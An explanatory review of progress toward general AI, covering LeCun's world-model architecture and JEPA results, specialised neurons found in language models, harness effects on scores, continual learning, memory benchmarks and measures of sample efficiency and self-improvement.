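- The perception module estimates the current state of the world from sensors.
- The world model fills in what perception missed and predicts what would follow from a given action.
- The cost module gives each predicted state a number for how bad it is. One part of it is fixed, such as a penalty for damage, and another part, the critic, learns to predict future costs.
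- The actor proposes sequences of actions.
- The short-term memory keeps track of current and predicted states and their costs.

Suppose a car with this design approaches a junction. The perception module locates another car on the side road. The actor proposes keeping the same speed, the world model predicts that the other car might not stop, and the cost module gives the possible collision a high cost. The actor then adjusts the plan until the predicted cost is low, in this case by slowing down. The car carries out only the first step of the plan, then repeats the process.

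The world model shouldn't try to predict everything. A driver, for example, doesn't need to know how each leaf beside the road will move. LeCun therefore proposed a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts an abstract summary of the next stretch of video instead of every pixel. Engineers can stack JEPAs so that higher levels predict further ahead in less detail. When someone makes crêpes, a high level predicts that they will fetch flour, milk and eggs, and the lowest level predicts the path of their hand over the next few milliseconds.

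The design was unfinished in 2022 because nobody had worked out how to build the configurator, exactly how to train the critic, or how to use the memory.

### How far the design has come

LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and now runs his own company, AMI Labs. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that it has $1.03 billion to spend on the approach. He still considers language models a dead end, according to Dina's *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026). ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026) reports that in September an AMI vice-president said the company was in a "research and building phase" and would not discuss products.

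The stacked version now works on some simple tasks. In *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, a simulated four-legged robot had to find its way through a maze. The system succeeded 18% of the time with one level and 73% of the time with three, and planning took less computation with three. The higher levels kept track of the robot's position but lost much of the information about its legs, as LeCun's theory predicts. A fourth level didn't help, though, and three levels did poorly at pushing a T-shaped block, probably because the recordings were too short to train the top level properly.

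This is good evidence that planning at several timescales helps, but it tests only part of LeCun's design. The system has no configurator or critic, and its cost function is only the distance between the predicted state and the goal.

Two other results from October 2026 suggest that size and joint training matter a great deal, as they do for language models. *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) trained world models with 22 million to 8 billion parameters on recordings from 12 kinds of robot. Prediction error fell predictably as training compute grew. Models with at least 2 billion parameters kept the gripper closed after grasping an object, while smaller ones often opened it by accident and dropped the object. *LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026) trained a single model to predict the world and choose actions at the same time, whereas earlier JEPA systems usually learned these in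 stages. Success on tasks involving contact with objects rose from 28.6% to 89.7%.

World models haven't yet had a fair comparison with language models at the same scale. In RoboJEPA, only models trained with more than 10²² operations could solve the simulated object-handling tasks. Training Grok 3 took more than 10,000 times that much compute. But more than four years after LeCun's proposal, nobody appears to have published a system with all six modules working together.

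### Divisions that form during training

The opposing view is that engineers don't need to choose the modules, because training will create useful ones. Gato, for example, used one network to chat, play games and control a robot arm. LeCun's design also relies partly on training. Its modules are differentiable, which means that a computer can calculate how a small change in any of them would affect the score that training minimizes, and adjust them all together. The disagreement is about whether engineers should divide the system into modules in advance.

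Neural networks sometimes develop specialised parts without being designed to. Han and colleagues cite an image-recognition network that developed separate parts for faces and objects when trained on both. *Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models* (2025) found that parts of language models specialise in the nested structure of human grammar, even in meaningless sentences.

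Han and colleagues searched for broader divisions in six language models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They used 46 tasks from four areas that rely on different networks in the human brain: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. They paired each question with a nearly identical one that had a different answer, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. For each neuron (a small computing unit in the model), they estimated how much swapping its activity between the two questions would affect the answer. They then selected the most important 0.1% of neurons for each task, which is about 2,300 of the 2.3 million neurons in the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1.

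These sets overlapped by an average of 12.9% for two tasks in the same area and 3.0% for two tasks in different areas. Han and colleagues then disabled the neurons most important to one task by setting their activity to what it would have been for the twin question, and tested the model on the other tasks.

| Neurons disabled | Fall in accuracy on other tasks in the same area | Fall on tasks in other areas |
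|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 points | under 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |
| Average over all pairs of tasks | 25.9 points | 2.5 points |

Models with disabled language neurons made grammatical mistakes but could still mostly reason. Disabling physical reasoning neurons instead led models to wrong conclusions, which they expressed in well-formed sentences. Brain injuries can have similarly selective effects.

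These groups of neurons are not modules in Fodor's sense, because none of them is encapsulated. They are in the same layers, and every layer reads from and adds to a shared stream of information. Even two tasks in the same area mostly had different top neurons.

Other studies have found less clear divisions. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) tested 17 models in English and Chinese. Disabling the neurons that seemed most important for Chinese hurt Chinese significantly more than English in all 17, but disabling the English ones hurt English significantly more in only five. The result also depended on how the researchers defined a neuron's importance. *Decodable But Not Detachable* (2026) cites evidence that neurons can be especially active for one language without being necessary for it. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms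 dissociated in language models?*, add that harming a model's performance on a task doesn't show that one has found everything the task relies on. Han and colleagues' experiments show that certain neurons matter much more for some tasks than for others, but not that those neurons could do the tasks by themselves.

Han and colleagues suggest that specialisation prevents interference, so that learning about one subject doesn't overwrite what was learned about another. One theory about the brain is that specialisation saves energy because fewer neurons are active at once, but this wouldn't explain specialisation in language models, because their training doesn't penalise active neurons. If specialisation is a general principle of intelligent systems, as Han and colleagues think it may be, general intelligence may need to be modular in a loose sense without anyone having to build the modules.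 However, all six models learned from text that people wrote, so some of their resemblance to the brain may come from the way people divide up subjects.

Forecasters can't get much early warning from these divisions. Han and colleagues could look for them in the larger models only by using questions those models already answered correctly, so an ordinary test would have revealed the ability sooner. Still, the finer divisions seem to come with ability, since GPT-2, which couldn't do the reasoning tasks, showed only a broad split between language and everything else.

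### Testing a model or a whole system

Burnell and colleagues at DeepMind avoid the question of structure by judging what a system accomplishes rather than how. They favor testing the whole system, including its tools, partly because companies often don't disclose how their products work and the components may be hard to separate. The brain has distinct systems too, and an ordinary intelligence test measures their combined performance.

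A drawback of this approach, which Burnell and colleagues acknowledge, is that the intelligence we attribute to a model depends on its harness. They compare this to concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when someone hands them a calculator. With the same parameters, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between moves.

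Each figure measures a combination of model and harness, so neither is Astra's true score. The score with the best general-purpose harness is the better guide to what AI will be able to do next year, because writing a harness usually takes much less time than training a new model. If a model needs only a modest piece of software to gain an ability, somebody will probably write it soon.

It also matters how general the harness is. A harness that preserves a model's reasoning helps with almost any long task, while one full of strategies for a single game is more like the calculator, which helps only with arithmetic. One way to tell them apart is to try the same harness on unrelated tasks. The Duke researchers' harness helped greatly with one game but not with another.

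### Can structure predict which abilities will arrive late?

A forecaster could list the parts that a mind seems to need, check which ones current systems lack, and expect the abilities that depend on them to arrive last. This method would have worked well for long-term memory. An ordinary language model's parameters stay fixed after training, so it can't store anything new in them. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for storing long-term memories, although GPT-5 scored higher than GPT-4 in most other areas.

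A network without a separate module for a job may still be able to do that job, so checking for modules would have been a poor test of planning. LeCun proposed a separate world model partly so that machines could plan in unfamiliar situations. Language models have no such module, yet by late 2026 several could explore the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, work out the rules and plan their way to the goal. They may have developed something like a world model during training, just as they seem to have developed specialised neurons for physical and social reasoning.

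The argument from structure is stronger when it rests on an operation that a system can't perform at all, such as changing its own parameters while in use. Even then, engineers may be able to add an external substitute, such as a file of notes. Connecting separate components used to be notoriously difficult in AI, but it is easier when one of them is a language model that can read the others' output and call them when needed. A gap in a system's structure can therefore show which ability will need extra engineering, but it is a poor guide to how long that engineering will take.

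LeCun's argument may still hold for robots and cars, where language models have less of a track record. His driving example could be used to test it. If a system with a built-in world model learned to drive after about 20 hours of practice, while systems without one still needed vastly more, that would be strong evidence that the structure matters.

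## Is learning on its own the missing ability?

A language model can't change its own parameters while people are using it, and several writers think this is the main difference between current AI and AGI. Someone who starts a new job can improve at it for years while keeping most of the skills they already had. Researchers call this ability continual learning.

### Four ways to learn

Suppose a company uses a language model to edit reports, and a manager keeps correcting its tables. The system could learn from this in several ways:

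- The model can follow the corrections for the rest of the conversation, because they are in the text it is reading. It loses them when the conversation ends.
- The harness can save a note, such as "put units in the column headings", and show it to the model in later conversations.
- The developer can train the model further on the corrections. This changes its parameters, so it no longer needs the note.
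- The system can notice for itself that it is bad at tables and decide to practise them.

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark paper, counts a lasting change to either a system's notes or its parameters as learning. It also sorts systems into five tiers by how much they decide for themselves. At the lowest tier, fixed rules determine what a system learns from and stores, while at the highest the system chooses its own research problems. Products such as OpenAI's Codex are mostly at the lowest tier, though they have begun to choose which notes to keep.

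### Why new training can erase old skills

Changing the parameters seems closest to how people learn, but it is risky because a network uses the same parameters for many skills. Researchers showed in 1989 that training a network on one task after another could overwrite what it had learned first, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

A network with only two parameters, w₁ and w₂, shows how training on one task can undo what was learned for another. Suppose the network does task A correctly when w₁ + w₂ = 10, and training has set both to 5. It does task B correctly when w₁ = 9, whatever w₂ is. Training on B alone raises w₁ to 9 and leaves w₂ at 5. The sum is now 14, so the network can no longer do task A. Values of 9 and 1 would work for both tasks, but the data for B contains no information about what w₂ should be.

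Developers can mix old examples into the new training, which here would bring w₂ down to 1. They can also penalise changes to parameters that an old task relies on, but here protecting w₁ would stop the network from learning B. Or they can freeze the original network and train a small set of extra parameters for each new task.

Forgetting is a practical problem in industry. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) studied machine-maintenance models at the engineering company Bosch, using five years of data on 25 product configurations. Bosch introduced new configurations while older ones stayed in production, and its machines produce too much sensor data to keep it all and retrain from scratch. Methods designed to limit forgetting reduced cost-related measures by more than 40% compared with alternatives such as ordinary further training.

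So forgetting is manageable in a narrow system but harder to manage in a general model, partly because it is harder to detect. Bosch can check 25 configurations after every update, but a language model can do too many things for any developer to check them all.

### The argument that AGI depends on it

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, made the best-known case for watching this ability in a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast. He had spent over a hundred hours building small language-model tools for jobs such as tidying transcripts and picking clips to post, and he rated the models five out of ten. He still hired people for this work because they improved with practice.

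Patel compares using a language model to teaching the saxophone to a series of students who each get one attempt. At the first mistake, the teacher sends the student away and writes instructions for the next one, who has never played either. Nobody will learn the saxophone this way, however good the instructions become.

He did find that models learned within a session. After he rewrote several paragraphs of an essay, the model made good suggestions for the next one, but it lost what it had learned about his taste when the session ended. Saving a summary didn't fully solve the problem. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, would often undo a hard-won improvement because the summary left out the reason for it.

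Patel thought AI would replace less than a quarter of white-collar employment if its progress stopped at that time. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. He expected AI's value to jump sharply once it could do this, because copies working in different jobs could pool what they learned.

*Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* adds an argument based on the money companies pay suppliers to build practice environments, which teach models to use web browsers or make financial models in Excel. Patel argues that this spending is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that AGI isn't imminent if they won't. But the argument leaves out a third possibility, that teaching enough common skills in advance would leave a model little to learn in most jobs.

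*AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling*, a 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, rejects that possibility. The post, originally titled "Frozen skills aren't general intelligence", argues that having a skill includes being able to adapt when the task changes. DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the top league of the strategy game *StarCraft II*, but its win rate then levelled off. Some top players suspected that they had played it often enough to learn its weaknesses. According to the post, such a system would do well in a best-of-five match on one day but lose a best-of-100 match spread over a month. The post puts the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 at less than one in 1,000.

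That confidence partly relied on a claim that is no longer true. The post said that language models had never produced a correct new idea in any academic field, and that making them a million times larger probably wouldn't change this. Within a year, GPT-6 Astra had improved bounds on the gaps between primes. But that result doesn't refute the argument about changing tasks, because the rules of mathematics stay the same while a model works on a proof.

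### How to test long-term memory

The AGI Score of Hendrycks and colleagues gives long-term memory storage ten of its 100 points. The evaluator shows the system some material, gives it 48 hours' or a week's worth of other experience, and then asks about the material in a new session with external tools switched off.

Four of the points are for linking things, such as faces with names. In one example, a user says they now weigh 160 pounds instead of 155, and a week later asks for their body mass index. The system should use the new weight without a reminder. Three points are for remembering the gist of stories, films and past conversations, and three are for recalling details exactly, such as a phone number. GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored zero on all three parts.

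The rules give internet search as an example of an external tool, but don't specify whether a memory file built into the product also counts as one. Such a file could easily store a phone number, so how it is classified could change the score a lot.

It's also unclear how much experience 48 hours is for a machine. A person who read 250 words a minute for 16 hours a day would get through about 640,000 tokens in two days, while a model writing 65 tokens a second without a break would produce 11 million. A model that can take in a million tokens at once could reread all 640,000 tokens but not all 11 million.

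Adam Khoja, one of Hendrycks's co-authors, expects ordinary engineering to fill most of the gaps in GPT-5's profile. Khoja and Hiscott (2025) write in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* that memory storage is the exception and needs a breakthrough, though perhaps one no larger than the first reasoning models. Khoja gives a 50% chance that a company will release a model with an AGI Score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030.

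This forecast covers more than memory, but it implies one for memory storage, which is worth 10 percentage points. A system with none of those points can score at most 90%, so a score above 95% requires more than half of them. Khoja must therefore think it at least 50% likely that a system will earn more than half of them by the end of 2028. That is compatible with Patel's later date, because remembering a phone number for two days is much easier than learning a job.

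### Can notes and retraining do the same job?

In two replies under Patel's essay, commenters argue that developers can get most of the benefit with existing methods. One of the people behind *AI 2027* expects developers to move gradually to retraining a model every week, and eventually every day, on data that includes its experience at work. This commenter gave even odds of human-like learning on the job by the end of 2028, four years before Patel's date, mainly because they expect AI to be speeding up AI research by then.

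Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that people mostly learn on the job by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting. Reinforcement learning could work in much the same way. AI is worse than people at judging its own work and learns less from each example, but Greenblatt considers these differences of degree, and both are shrinking. He also thought that inability to learn wasn't what held models back in most useful work. In software, they failed because they were bad at acting as agents or got confused.

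Greenblatt's last point has held up well. Models now complete software tasks that take people about a week and have proved new theorems, all without lasting changes to their parameters. A forecaster who treated continual learning as the bottleneck for everything would have failed to predict most of the progress since mid-2025.

But those achievements are mostly on self-contained tasks that require little knowledge of a particular workplace. On tasks from METR's own software, where such knowledge matters, AI's results were in line with how long the tasks took newcomers, who needed 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers.

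A factor of 5 to 18 is between 2.3 and 4.2 doublings of the time horizon, so accumulated experience is worth roughly 8 to 15 months of progress at the recent pace. A newer model might therefore make up for its unfamiliarity with a project through greater ability alone. That is less likely when the missing knowledge isn't in the files, such as why a client dislikes a certain design.

Each substitute also has a weakness. Notes record only what someone manages to put into words. Rereading a history takes more computation as the history grows. Frequent retraining on customers' work requires their permission. A lesson from one company may also be wrong at another, so the developer might need separate parameters for each customer.

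### Reading a learning curve

In an ordinary benchmark, the system does each task with no memory of the others, so the benchmark can't measure this kind of learning. Testing for it requires a series of related tasks. Such a series could show, for example, that system A starts at 60% and gains one point with each task, while system B starts at 40% and gains five.

| | Task 1 | Task 4 | Task 6 | Task 10 | Average of all ten |
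|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 60% | 63% | 65% | 69% | 64.5% |
| System B | 40% | 55% | 65% | 85% | 62.5% |

A has the higher average, but B is ahead from the seventh task on. An employer might prefer A for two weeks of work but would prefer B for a year.

A rising curve doesn't prove that a system is learning, since the later tasks might just be easier. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, therefore run each system twice, once with its experience of earlier tasks and once with a fresh start on every task. They calculate

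normalised gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

If A would score 60% and B 40% on every task from a fresh start, A's gain is 4.5 / 40 ≈ 11% and B's is 22.5 / 60 ≈ 38%. If the later tasks were easier, the fresh-start scores would rise too, and the gains would be smaller.

### What the benchmarks found

One of the six tasks in Asawa and colleagues' benchmark has a model answer 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The tables have cryptic names, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. The model can make up to 15 exploratory searches per question, and its score is the share of those searches it doesn't use, so a model that uses three gets 80%. Halfway through, the database changes, and some of what the model has learned becomes wrong.

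These are some of the results across all six tasks. A reward of zero is GPT-5.4's score without memory, and 100% is the maximum.

| Type of memory | Model | Reward | Gain | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.3% | 25.4% | $30 |
| Full history | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 20.1% | $18 |
| Mem0, which searches stored memories | GPT-5.4 | 15.1% | 20.2% | $18 |
| ACE, which maintains a playbook | GPT-5.4 | 4.6% | 8.6% | $63 |
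| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 8.0% | 7.8% | $14 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.5% | 18.2% | $32 |

Every system that Asawa and colleagues tested had a positive average gain, so models with fixed parameters can learn from experience. But even the best system captured only about a quarter of the possible improvement. The leaderboard has no human scores, so it doesn't show how far this is below human learning. Models often kept a wrong early belief after feedback contradicted it.

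The two notepad systems are a real case of the pattern in the worked example. Sonnet 4.6 had the lower reward but more than twice the gain. Only the difference in gain is larger than the margin of error.

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history works better than dedicated memory systems. With GPT-5.4, ACE and the notepad did worse than the full history, but the gain from Mem0 was about the same. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the notepad had a higher reward and gain than the full history. The benchmark also favours full histories because each series has only tens of tasks. After a year in a job, the history might be too long to reread. No system in the comparison changed its parameters, so the results don't show whether changing them would work better.

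*Continual Learning Exam*, from October 2026, uses tasks closer to office work. Experts wrote 120 of them with five levels each, and an agent has to pass one level to reach the next. In one task, the agent first lists the bug fixes in a newer version of a chip design, later adapts one of them to the company's older chip, and finally writes a notice for customers. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of all levels and completed all five in 23.3% of the tasks.

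These figures don't show that the system learned anything. If it had a fixed 75% chance of passing each level it reached, it would pass (0.75 + 0.75² + … + 0.75⁵) / 5 ≈ 46% of the levels and complete 0.75⁵ ≈ 24% of the tasks, which almost exactly matches the results. But the later levels build on earlier work, so keeping up a 75% pass rate might itself require learning. A run with the agent's notes erased after each level would help settle whether it learned. The agents also passed more levels (a median of 5.3 percentage points more) when they could revise a failed submission after feedback, but revising a submission doesn't show that they would do better on later work.

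Other benchmarks apply the idea to particular fields. SWE-Bench-CL (2025) puts software bugs from the same project in sequence. *ContinualSkillBench* (2026) has five series of 100 subtasks, and compares agents that save reusable skills with agents that do each subtask independently. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) tests whether an agent's earlier machine-learning projects change how it starts a new one, what it tries and how well it does. This last kind of test could be especially useful to forecasters, because an agent that got better at research with each project would speed up AI development.

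### Sample efficiency

A system that learns continually could still learn too slowly to be useful. The forum post on frozen skills calls low sample efficiency, meaning little improvement from a given amount of experience, an even bigger obstacle than memory. AlphaStar practised for the equivalent of 60,000 years. A professional player who had spent 16 hours a day on the game from birth to the age of 35 would have practised for only 23 years, so people learn *StarCraft II* more than 2,500 times as fast.

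The comparison is less fair than it looks, because a person comes to the game already able to see, plan and understand what an army is, whereas AlphaStar began with little more than recordings of people's games. Models first trained on a wide range of material can learn something new much faster. On the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra needed about half as many moves as people did. Its earlier training used an enormous amount of data, but an employer would care more about how quickly it learns a new task.

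Running many copies of an AI system can also make up for its poor sample efficiency. If a system needs 2,500 times as much experience as a person, 2,500 copies could collect it in the time one person would take, provided they could combine what they learned. This would work for a common job such as bookkeeping, but not for learning the preferences of a particular manager, who can give only limited feedback.

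Greenblatt argues that AI will probably automate AI research before it matches the best people's sample efficiency. He estimates that a human brain performs about 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, and he expected training runs to reach 10²⁷ soon, over 3,000 times as many. If an AI could learn as efficiently as the best people without using more computation than a brain does, training runs of that size would produce a vastly superhuman AI. If he is right, human-level sample efficiency would be a poor early warning of AGI, because it might arrive after AGI.

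### The self-improvement coefficient

Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, proposes a direct measure of how fast a system improves itself. It uses an index of capability from 0 to 1, which combines ten scores for qualities such as planning, memory and the ability to revise its own workings. The self-improvement coefficient is

κ = increase in the index / resources spent

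If an agent spends $20,000 rewriting its own tools and its index rises from 0.78 to 0.84, κ is 0.003 per $1,000. Chojecki's second level of autonomy requires κ to stay above zero for at least seven days in a row in at least one field. The two higher levels require κ to exceed a threshold in several fields.

Measuring improvement per dollar distinguishes an efficient learner from one with a large budget. But the formula doesn't show that the agent caused the improvement. The resources include human operators' time, so an engineer's work could also raise κ. Chojecki partly addresses this with a separate score for self-revision, which subtracts any improvement in a frozen copy of the agent. If the frozen copy in the example had risen to 0.80, only 0.04 of the gain would count.

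The index is also a geometric mean, which has the same drawback here as it does for the AGI Score. An agent that can't revise itself scores zero, however good it becomes at everything else.

The biggest weakness is the lack of real data. Chojecki illustrates the scale with synthetic experiments and lets whoever runs an audit choose the threshold for κ. Nobody yet knows what value an ordinary coding agent would get, or how large a value should worry a forecaster. Chojecki also proves that, under certain conditions, an agent that improves fast enough will eventually become superintelligent, but only measurements of real agents could show whether any meet those conditions.
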